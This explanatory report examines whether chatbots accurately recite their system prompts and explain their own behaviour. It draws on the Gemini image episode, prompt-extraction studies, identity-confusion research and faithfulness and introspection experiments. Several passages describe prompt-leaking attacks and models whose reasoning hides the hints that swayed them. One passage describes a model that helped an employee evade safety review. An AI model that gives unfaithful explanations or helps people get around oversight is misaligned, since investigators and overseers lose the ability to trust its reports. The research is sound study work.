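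Accounts differ on whether Gemini's chat model wrote the requests. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes the chatbot adding its own interpretation to a request and sending it to Imagen 2, Google's image generator. Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, citing unnamed people close to the project, describes a longer chain in which Gemini passed the request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite prompts. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become several requests, such as an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls, an African American woman holding a wrench, and a Native American in a hard hat.

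Solana was writing a polemic against Google's diversity policies, and his sources were unhappy employees. But the chain he describes is specific, and it fits the four pictures of Founding Fathers well, since each would have had its own request with a different ethnicity.

Using a separate model to rewrite requests also makes what users extracted less reliable. The chat model does not write the expanded request, so it can repeat that text only if the software sends it back. The rewriting rules would be even harder to recover. According to Solana's sources, Google gave its pages-long diversity instructions to a third model, which generated examples for training the rewriter. If so, those instructions may not have been in any model's context when a user made a request, in which case a chatbot could not have copied them.

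Gemini's captions about "diverse" revolutionaries suggest that something did get back to the chat model, unless it had learned the same habit separately.

### Google's post of 23 February

The day after the pause, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), in which senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan named two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

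Raghavan confirmed in the post that the variety in the pictures came from a deliberate adjustment, which Google hadn't meant to apply to historical scenes. He also wrote that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to create images of any particular group, and gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as a request that should work. On this account, the refusal that Fox Business reported happened because the model had become too cautious, and the guideline Gemini cited was at best a misreading of its rules.

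Raghavan named Imagen 2 as the model beneath the feature but did not mention prompt rewriting, inserted terms or a system prompt. His reference to "tuning" is ambiguous. In machine learning, the word often means further training, which changes a model's weights, but OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 also refers to "tuning the system prompt", which means editing text. If Solana's sources are right, Google did use further training, but on a model that rewrote requests. Raghavan's statement is compatible with all of these arrangements, so it neither confirms nor refutes what users got from Gemini about inserted words.

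The post ends with a reminder that hallucinations are a known problem with all language models. That has little to do with the historical pictures, which by Raghavan's own account resulted from an adjustment Google made on purpose.

Google's other statements that week were no more specific. Jack Krawczyk, a product director for Gemini, wrote that Google designs its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would tune it further for historical subjects. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* treats the rewriting as fact and promises that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would discuss on a podcast, in Platformer's words, "why Gemini rewrites your prompts to show you more diversity". According to a listener's summary, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis gave only the generic answer that the tool should do what the user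 wants. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* still treats it as uncertain whether Gemini used the technique. The pictures, the captions and the employees' account make it very likely that the Gemini app rewrote requests in February 2024, but Google does not appear to have acknowledged this publicly.

### When the displayed prompt is not the one sent

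A chatbot that can read an expanded request may still not be reading the version sent to the image generator. In a bug report about Gemini 3, a much later model, a user said they let Gemini choose a subject and got a picture of a goose. When they asked Gemini to describe the picture from the prompt it had sent, it described glowing mushrooms. The user's theory is that Gemini writes several drafts, sends one to the image generator and stores another in the conversation. This is a single report, the user was guessing from outside the system, and Gemini may have made up the mushrooms.

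A more ordinary mismatch arises when a tool writes a separate request for each image, as Solana's sources describe. A user who asks for "the prompt" and gets one paragraph may be seeing the text behind only one of four images.

An exact copy of the prompt may also leave out part of what shaped the picture. If OpenAI's filter flagged a DALL·E 3 image as sexually suggestive, the software resubmitted the same prompt with a setting that steered the generator away from such images.

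### Reading the prompt without asking the chatbot

OpenAI's interface for programmers offered a more direct way to see the rewritten request, returning it with each DALL·E 3 image in a field called revised_prompt. The user doesn't have to rely on a chatbot's memory, and anyone can repeat the request and compare the results. Baum and Villasenor compared rewritten requests and found that the wording of the original mattered. In their tests, "a group of rich people" led to a rewritten request that mentioned diversity, while "rich people" did not. They inferred that certain words triggered what amounted to a diversity filter. The rewritten text supports that inference but doesn't show the instruction behind it.

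Google has offered developers a similar tool, a language model that adds detail to requests for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4, described in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. Rewriting is on by default. In Google's example, an 18-word request for an oil painting of a raccoon in formal clothes produces two images and two different rewritten prompts, one with a tuxedo and the other with a black jacket. The software returns the rewritten text only if the original request has fewer than 30 words, so for longer requests a developer has to switch rewriting off and see how the images change. The documentation covers a product for programmers and gives image quality as the reason for rewriting, so it shows that Google uses the technique but not what happened inside the Gemini app in 2024.

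Sometimes the image itself shows the words added to a prompt. In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for showing a wider range of people when a request, such as "firefighter", specified neither race nor gender. The company said it applied the technique "at the system level" and gave no further detail. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts that Andy Baio posted the results of a test the same day. When he gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished request "a sign that spells", it drew people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to the end of some requests, so the generator took them as the text for the sign.

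New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. His request for "a person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK", and a pixel-art version produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that readable text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the company modified "underspecified" requests by adding a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". Users had found the mechanism before OpenAI described it, without asking a model how it worked.

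The test works best on a system that adds words to the end of a request. A language model that rewrites the whole request might notice the unfinished phrase and invent text for the sign. An online comment about the Gemini episode says the test also worked there, producing a medieval English king whose sign read "black african". The commenter was repeating someone else's finding, so this is hearsay.

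Newer image models make these checks harder. Schmid, Kilpatrick and Fortin (2025) write in *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results* that Google trained that model to process text and images "in a single, unified step". Such a model may not need to send a separate prompt to an image generator, so there may be no rewritten request to recover. It may instead reason before drawing. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* advises developers who use Gemini 3 Pro Image to pass "thought signatures" back to the model at each turn so that it keeps the context of its earlier reasoning. If their software doesn't do this, a user who asks about the previous picture may be questioning a model that has lost the reasoning behind it. Google is also moving developers to these models. Firebase's *ย้ายข้อมูลจาก Imagen ไปยังโมเดล Gemini Nano Banana* explains how to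 replace Imagen, the line with the documented rewriter, in existing apps.

A day after Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025, a blogger asked it for its base prompt and received several segments of instructions. *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025) reproduces them, but the blogger could not tell whether they were real.

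## How accurately chatbots repeat their instructions

The blogger who got a list of instructions from Gemini 2.5 had no original to compare it with. Researchers avoid this problem by writing a system prompt themselves, giving it to a model, and comparing the model's recitation with the original. These experiments show that models copy well, but hardly anyone has tested how often a model makes up a prompt.

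### Copying and inventing

A language model can copy text because it predicts each token from the earlier tokens in its context, using a mechanism called *attention*. If the bookshop chatbot's system prompt contains "Recommend our own editions first" and its reply so far is "Recommend our own", the model gives "editions" a very high probability because that word followed the same three words in the prompt. Each copied word makes the match longer and the next word easier to predict.

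Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random code of 16 letters and digits into the system prompts of 363 models, with an order never to reveal it, and had an AI agent try to extract it. The agent got the exact code from 296 models. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so these models must have copied it rather than guessed. The researchers counted a model as soon as it produced the code once and did not penalize wrong codes. The result therefore shows that most of the models can repeat text they were told to withhold, but not how often a given recitation is accurate.

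When a model has no system prompt, a request for one triggers the same computation, but there is no earlier passage to copy. The model may answer that it has no system prompt. Otherwise, it is likely to imitate the prompts it saw in training, which tend to open with the assistant's name and maker, followed by its tone and what it must refuse. The imitation is as fluent as a copy would be.

A recitation can also mix copied and invented text. Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025) reports that Richard Weiss, who extracted the long document about Claude's values, said Claude models since Claude 4 tend to make up sections at the start of their system prompt. This may be because a model has little earlier text to match when it writes its first words.

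### Tests with known prompts

*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) measured how much of a known prompt models repeat. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The prompts were 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages from conversations that people had shared online, and 153 descriptions of roles such as food critic. The researchers tried up to 105 times to extract each prompt, and a program then picked the text most likely to be right.

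An extraction attempt counted as an exact match if every sentence of the prompt appeared word for word in the extracted text. It counted as an approximate match if at least 90% of the prompt's tokens appeared in the right order, possibly with other words in between. For example, an attempt that extracted 184 of a prompt's 200 tokens in order (92%) would be an approximate match.

By the approximate measure, the models repeated between 68% (Alpaca-7B, a small model) and 95% (the largest Llama 2) of the prompts, and GPT-4 repeated 86%. Exact scores were much lower, between 43% and 74%. One version of Vicuna scored 94% on the approximate measure but only 43% on the exact one. Part of the gap is trivial, because one changed capital letter spoils an exact match. The gap is still a reason for caution when an argument depends on the precise wording of an instruction.

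Neither measure penalizes additions. If a model repeats the whole prompt and then adds a rule of its own, the attempt still counts as a perfect success. During incidents, people usually care about one surprising line, and a recitation can score above 90% while omitting that line or including one that nobody wrote.

#### Scoring a text by its agreement with others

Someone who extracts a prompt from a real product has no original to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller model to estimate how much of the hidden prompt a text contained, based on the same chatbot's other outputs. They reasoned that copies of the same prompt should resemble each other more than invented ones would.

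When the estimator was more than 90% confident in a text, it was right over 90% of the time for most models, on all three sources of prompts. For Alpaca-7B it was right 80% of the time. The estimator learned to tell good copies of a prompt from bad ones, but the researchers did not test it on a model that had no prompt.

#### The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison

The same researchers then extracted prompts from commercial chatbots. Most of the companies kept their prompts secret, but Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted one for Claude 3 on X, so the researchers could compare it with the text they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet. Apart from small differences in wording, the two were nearly the same. The extracted text lacked three sentences, about helping to express widely held views, avoiding stereotypes and handling controversial topics. It also had an extra sentence stating that Claude couldn't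 open links or videos.

Zhang and colleagues thought it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt, because separate extraction attempts left out the same sentences. The two texts support this. The published prompt is dated 4 March 2024 and the extracted one 13 March, and the extra sentence appears exactly where the three missing ones had been, as it would if someone had replaced them. If so, Claude's recitation was more up to date than the published prompt, but nobody outside Anthropic can be sure without a published copy from 13 March.

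### Agreement as a test

Many people now treat an extracted prompt as proven real when repeated attempts produce the same text. Willison (username simonw) made a version of this argument in an exchange with mvdtnz on the forum Hacker News in July 2025. He wrote that people using different methods get the same prompts, that language models are very good at repeating text they have just seen, and that he had never seen an invented system prompt fool people.

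The argument is strongest when the chatbot certainly has a prompt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms where people build chatbots largely by writing system prompts. They concluded that 1,064 had leaked their system prompts. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm the text. Otherwise, they accepted it if consistent content appeared in at least 7 of 10 attempts and two researchers separately judged it to be a leak.

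Researchers got one travel-planning application to give them a prompt containing a key for an online map service, and the developer cancelled the key after they reported it. The key is much better confirmation than 7 attempts out of 10, because a model has no way to guess a working key.

#### The study of 41 commercial models

Relying on agreement between answers is harder to justify when nobody knows whether a prompt exists. In January 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues tried to extract system prompts from 41 commercial models for their paper *Just Ask*. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. A model's score was the average of two similarities, one between repeated attempts of the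 same kind and one between attempts of different kinds. They counted a score of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction.

All 41 models passed, but only 19 would have passed with a threshold of 0.85. The researchers also sorted the answers by quality. Only one model, Grok (2%), gave the actual text of its prompt. Another 29% gave detailed rules and priorities, and the remaining 68% gave little more than a name and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm.

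The main evidence that these answers are real prompts comes from comparing them with known text. The answer from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI had published. In tests where the researchers knew the prompt, answers tended to be closer to it when repeated attempts agreed more, with a correlation of 0.94. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence that agreement can be used to estimate accuracy when the true prompt is unknown.

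In March 2026, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked through a public software registry. This let Zheng, Wu and colleagues check some of the instructions they had earlier extracted from the chatbot. On their website, *System Prompt Open* (2026), they report that their extractions matched the leaked prompts with 85% to 95% accuracy. One extraction had missed two entire sections and about 40% of the detailed rules on coding style, and another had added details about the output format that were not in the source.

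#### Why agreement is not proof

Claude Code has a long, specific system prompt, so a match with the leaked source is informative. Most of the 41 models gave answers so general that agreement between a model's separate attempts means little. In the researchers' own example, a model answers that its maker is "Company Y", that it is helpful, harmless and honest, and that it declines harmful requests. Its answer in another attempt is much the same in different words. The two answers have a similarity of 0.891, and the researchers call this a successful extraction with high confidence. But almost any chatbot would describe itself this way because its developer trained it to behave like that, so the two answers could agree even if the model had no system prompt.

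Some of the models may have had no hidden system prompt from the company that made them, because programmers who use a model through an interface like OpenRouter usually write the system prompt themselves. According to the researchers' log, Claude Opus 4.5 described its identity and principles in one answer but denied having a verbatim document, which suggests it may have had no such prompt. The researchers still counted the answer as a success, with a score of 0.874.

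A model may receive a hidden prompt even when the developer hasn't given it one. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly. OpenAI was evidently adding at least the date.

The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. For the controlled tests on four leading models, Zheng and colleagues based the known prompts on answers that the same models had given earlier. A model that ignored its new system prompt and described itself from training, as it may have done the first time, would still give an answer resembling the "true" prompt. If the correlation comes from these tests, it partly measures how consistently models describe themselves.

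Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that for models whose prompts are not public, the score "measures agreement across attempts rather than accuracy". They also note that most of the recovered prompts are descriptions rather than verbatim text.

Researchers could test how good agreement is as evidence by running a model on their own computers with no system prompt, asking it for one, and scoring the answers in the same way. This would not be difficult, since 23 of the 41 models have downloadable weights. If the invented prompts rarely scored above 0.7, a score above that would be good evidence of a real prompt, but if they often did, it would be very weak evidence. None of the research teams mentioned so far ran this control, and nobody else appears to have published one.

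When a chatbot repeatedly gives the same account of its instructions, the agreement mainly shows that its answers have a stable source. That source may be the system prompt, a text learned in training, a web page that comes up in every search, or a decoy. On Hacker News, mvdtnz replied to Willison that a real system prompt could contain a false version to show to anyone who asks. Yang and colleagues describe this as a known defense, in which the developer plants a prominent fake instruction for people to extract. In their tests, defenses of this general type gave only limited protection, so a decoy would probably not hide the real prompt for long. However, a test based on agreement would accept a decoy that the chatbot repeated identically each time.

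### Models that name the wrong developer

A model's statement about who made it is one of the few parts of a recitation that anyone can check, because the developer is usually public knowledge. In the study of 41 models, 11 named the wrong developer in at least some attempts. They most often claimed to come from OpenAI (five models), DeepSeek (four) or Anthropic (four), and some named more than one developer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the researchers asked.

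Agreement does badly as a standard when tested directly on these answers. Step3 passed with a score of 0.77 despite contradicting itself about its maker. Six models that never named the right developer also passed. Their developers are very unlikely to have written prompts telling them that a competitor made them, so at least that part of each recitation was probably invented, yet it was consistent enough to count as a success.

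When a chatbot gives another chatbot's name or instructions as its own, the likely source is training data. Many developers train their models partly on text written by other companies' chatbots, and ordinary web pages now contain a lot of such text too. A model trained on thousands of copies of "I am ChatGPT, made by OpenAI" may repeat it when its context doesn't supply another name. *System Prompt Open* describes a related case, in which Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 sometimes began an answer about its instructions with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt and then corrected itself. Other models that outside developers had adapted from an existing one mixed pieces of the original model's prompt with their own.

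*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of "identity confusion", covers models that name the wrong maker, direct users to another company's documentation, or claim abilities that belong to another product. A user who asks such a model what its rules are may get another chatbot's rules.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried to get 16 models to misstate their identity. They hid questions about it inside puzzles, stories and pictures, and had another model judge the answers. The share of conversations in which a model directly gave a false identity ranged from 0% to 82% (MiniMax-M2.5). These figures overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, since Krishna and Jain expected the models to do well if asked directly.

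The rate fell from one version to the next, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity, but say this needs further study. A finding about one version of a chatbot can be out of date a few months later.

Outsiders can sometimes identify a model without relying on what it says about itself. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 services based on six models, ran the prompt extracted from each service on all six, and checked which model's outputs most resembled the service's. They picked the right model in 43 cases.

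### Cases that companies confirmed

Evidence about accuracy comes from both controlled experiments and public cases involving real products. In three well-known cases, someone at the company behind the chatbot confirmed the instructions users had extracted.

#### Bing's "Sydney" rules

In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, users got it to print a list of its rules. The list called the chatbot Sydney and told it not to reveal that name. Microsoft confirmed to Tom Warren of The Verge that the rules were genuine. The company said that Sydney was an internal code name from an earlier stage of the project, and that it was still adjusting the rules.

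Microsoft does not appear to have released a copy of the instructions, so the confirmation covers the list in general rather than each line. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the chatbot had dropped or reworded a rule. Zhang and colleagues later extracted a Bing prompt, which included an order to refuse to discuss its prompts, instructions or rules. They thought they had recovered it exactly, apart from translation errors, but they also had no original to compare it with.

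#### Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's prompt that read, "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI did not yet publish its prompts, so people were relying on what Grok displayed. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He did not dispute the wording, and no difference between the extracted line and the real one has come to light.

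Babuschkin also presented the episode as proof that xAI's prompts were open. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that this was only meant to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident. Grok repeated the text anyway, like the models that revealed the random code, so an instruction to keep a prompt secret is no sign that a recitation of it is false.

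Tufekci's text, three months later, never got such a confirmation.

#### The Claude document

The document that Weiss extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 is the most instructive of the three cases, because the text was real but the model was wrong about where it came from. While Weiss was extracting the system prompt, the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". He suspected the model had made it up, since he was used to that happening. He then had the model produce the section ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthesis. The full text was about 14,000 tokens long.

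Willison held off writing about the extracted document until Askell confirmed it on 2 December. Askell wrote that Anthropic was still revising the document, and that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but most were "pretty faithful". The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than twice as long as the extracted text. Anthropic had kept working on the document in the meantime, so the difference in length doesn't mean that Claude left out over half of it.

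Models usually repeat text from training less reliably than text in their context, so this degree of consistency surprised people who knew the field. Willison wrote on Hacker News, as simonw, that he had been skeptical until he read how methodically Weiss had compared repeated results. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes Weiss's first finds as hallucinated fragments, although Anthropic confirmed that the underlying document existed.

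In this case, ten matching attempts correctly indicated that a fixed text existed, but the model wrongly presented it as part of its system prompt. If the text had caused an incident, an investigator who believed the model would have looked for the cause in the system prompt, and editing that prompt would not have removed the text.

#### The cases that are missing

All three extractions were largely accurate, but they don't show how often extracted prompts are accurate in general. They are on the list because a company confirmed them, and companies have little reason to comment on an inaccurate text. If a chatbot invents a prompt and the company doesn't comment, the case remains unresolved, like Tufekci's text or the instructions that the blogger got from Gemini 2.5.

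The same problem weakens Willison's observation that he had never seen an invented system prompt fool people. Somebody can expose an invented prompt only by producing the original or showing that there wasn't one.

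## Whether chatbots can explain their own behaviour

A chatbot can recite an instruction correctly and still be wrong that the instruction caused its answer. An engineer at xAI could check in a minute whether the sentences Tufekci got from Grok were in its prompt, but reading the prompt would not be enough to show that those sentences made Grok bring up South Africa under a puppy photo.

Suppose a customer asks a bookshop's chatbot for a translation of the *Odyssey*. It recommends the shop's own edition and, when asked why, says it has instructions to recommend the shop's own editions first. Its system prompt does contain that instruction. The owner then deletes the instruction and asks for a translation 30 more times. The chatbot recommends the same edition every time because it's the only one the shop stocks, so the chatbot had described its instructions accurately but given the wrong reason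 for its recommendation.

Whether an instruction caused a chatbot's answer depends on what the model would have answered without it. The chatbot's context contains the instruction, the question and the answer it gave, but not that alternative answer. The model can therefore copy a rule from its context, but it has to estimate the rule's effect, and its estimate may be no better than that of a stranger reading the same conversation. Researchers can check by running the model again without the instruction, and most experiments on the subject rely on this comparison. They call an explanation *faithful* if it names what actually influenced the answer.

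### Cues that researchers planted

The simplest way to know what caused a chatbot's answer is to introduce the cause deliberately. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added features to hard reasoning questions that favored one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a remark that an authority preferred one of them. The models' answers moved toward the favored option, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned the feature. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models in this kind of test generally rationalized their choice instead of naming the bias. In classic experiments from the 1970s, people also confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

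Newer *reasoning models* write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but this record can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of completeness. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

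Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of the six kinds of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted the hint as the cause whenever a model switched to that wrong answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the reasoning had openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

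These figures depend heavily on the design of the test, so investigators have no single percentage for how candid chatbots are. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A second automated judging method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

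The models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged an answer key supposedly obtained through unauthorized access 79.4% of the time, a professor's supposed opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. Users often apply pressure of the last two kinds during incidents, when they accuse a chatbot of something or remind it of what it said before. A chatbot that gives in to such pressure may well leave it out of its explanation.

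Young also compared the reasoning with the answers that users see. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the questions only told the models to select an answer, so there was little reason to discuss influences in the visible text. The gap still matters when investigating an incident, because the fullest record of an influence is often in text that the user cannot see and that the model may no longer have when the user asks a follow-up question.

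Reasoning models can also fail to disclose a cause that is in their reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts into a model's reasoning a reason to omit something, such as Einstein, from its answer. In one version, the reason is that he is human and the model hates humans. In a milder version, it is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models did not disclose them.

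All these tests measure how often a model omits a real cause. The opposite error, blaming a cause that had no effect, matters at least as much during an incident. If chatbots often blame instructions that made no difference, "I was instructed to" is weak evidence even from a chatbot that rarely omits a real cause.

### Explanations that predict behavior

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, changing the age should be likely to change its answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employees who might quit, and whom a vehicle should spare in an accident.

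Each model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer to a similar question, with at most two details changed in most of the datasets, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

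For example, if the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% to 37%. This is the best recent evidence that chatbots' explanations contain information about their behavior, but even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the predictors' errors.

Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the stated principle can't have decided both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a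 similarly misleading explanation for the same question, so explanations from different companies' chatbots can agree and still be false.

Larger models are not always better at explaining their own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own answer to it would change. Their success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in the Qwen 3 family, whose weights anyone can download, but no clear trend among the commercial models that most people use.

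#### Behavior with no planted cause

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the conditions of an incident, because it studied odd behavior of unknown cause in real conversations. The researchers had a language model look for unexpected answers and then run 5 to 15 experiments on each, editing the prompt and sampling new answers. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, which showed that the original names had caused it.

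Two of their examples trace bad behavior to the system prompt. In one, a model invented a file name because of an instruction to respond with "NO other text", which prevented it from reporting that the file was missing. In the other, a model helped an employee secretly get around safety review and legal oversight because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Neither instruction mentions the behavior it caused, so an investigator could fail to recognize the responsible line even if the chatbot recited the prompt perfectly.

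Karvonen and colleagues then tried to train models to explain themselves. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behavior. Training improved its predictions until they were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversation from outside. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. Claims like these also make a chatbot's account of an incident persuasive.

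### Knowledge that outsiders lack

A chatbot's explanation would deserve more weight than a well-informed reader's if the model had information about itself that the reader could not get from the same text. Researchers call this *privileged access*.

Some of the evidence that chatbots can explain their own behaviour concerns habits learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in specific ways, such as writing insecure code. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025), the models could then describe the behaviour, with statements like "The code I write is insecure". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a related experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors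 in a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately. Plunkett and colleagues noted that the models might be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing a decision as they made it.

If these findings hold for commercial chatbots, a statement such as "I tend to distrust mainstream sources" may describe a real habit. The findings are not evidence for claims about how the habit arose, such as Grok's attribution of its behaviour to an "over-weighted subset of training data". A model can accurately describe its code as insecure without being able to identify who trained it to write that way or why.

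#### Predicting oneself

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be. Each model predicted its own replies more accurately than did a second model trained on the same facts about the first.

The models' advantage in predicting their own behavior had limits that matter for incidents. They did badly when the reply was long, and they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its behavior by simulating its reply internally, which would work for one character of a reply but not for several paragraphs.

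Song and colleagues raised a more basic objection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better than another model can, even without any inner access. They compared 21 models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and separately measured the probability it assigned to each sentence. If a model could look inward, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-twin's. They found no sign of this. Judging grammar is very different from explaining a scandal, but the objection applies to any experiment that compares a model with an outsider.

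The evidence from 2026 is split. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Me, Myself, and π* that leading models predict their own behavior better than other models do, without special training. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations helped predict its behavior more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Song and colleagues' objection weakens this result, since two models can agree on one question and still be very different. Karvonen and colleagues found no privileged access when they trained each of two models on data about itself and about the other, but the models were small, with about 8 billion weights. Commercial models may have some access that small ones lack, but Mayne and colleagues' figures suggest that it adds only modestly to what an observer can work out.

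### Concepts planted inside the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a model's self-knowledge by changing its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. He recorded the activations when the model read a request about a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might plant thoughts in its mind, added the pattern to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed a planted thought.

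A trial was a success if the model identified the planted thought and said it had detected one before using the word in its answer, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best settings. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a planted thought in 100 trials without one. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often raised false alarms, as did models trained only to predict text.

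There were several kinds of failure. In one, a model planted with the concept of the ocean answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey also warns that the models may invent details even when they identify the concept correctly. For instance, a successful answer may describe the thought as "overly intense", which the experiment provides no way to check.

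The low rate of false alarms depended on how Lindsey asked. When he asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup, it said yes in 20% of trials with nothing planted. With a concept planted, the rate rose to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model was aware of the concept. People who question a chatbot after a malfunction usually ask something closer to this second question, and a yes to it is much less informative.

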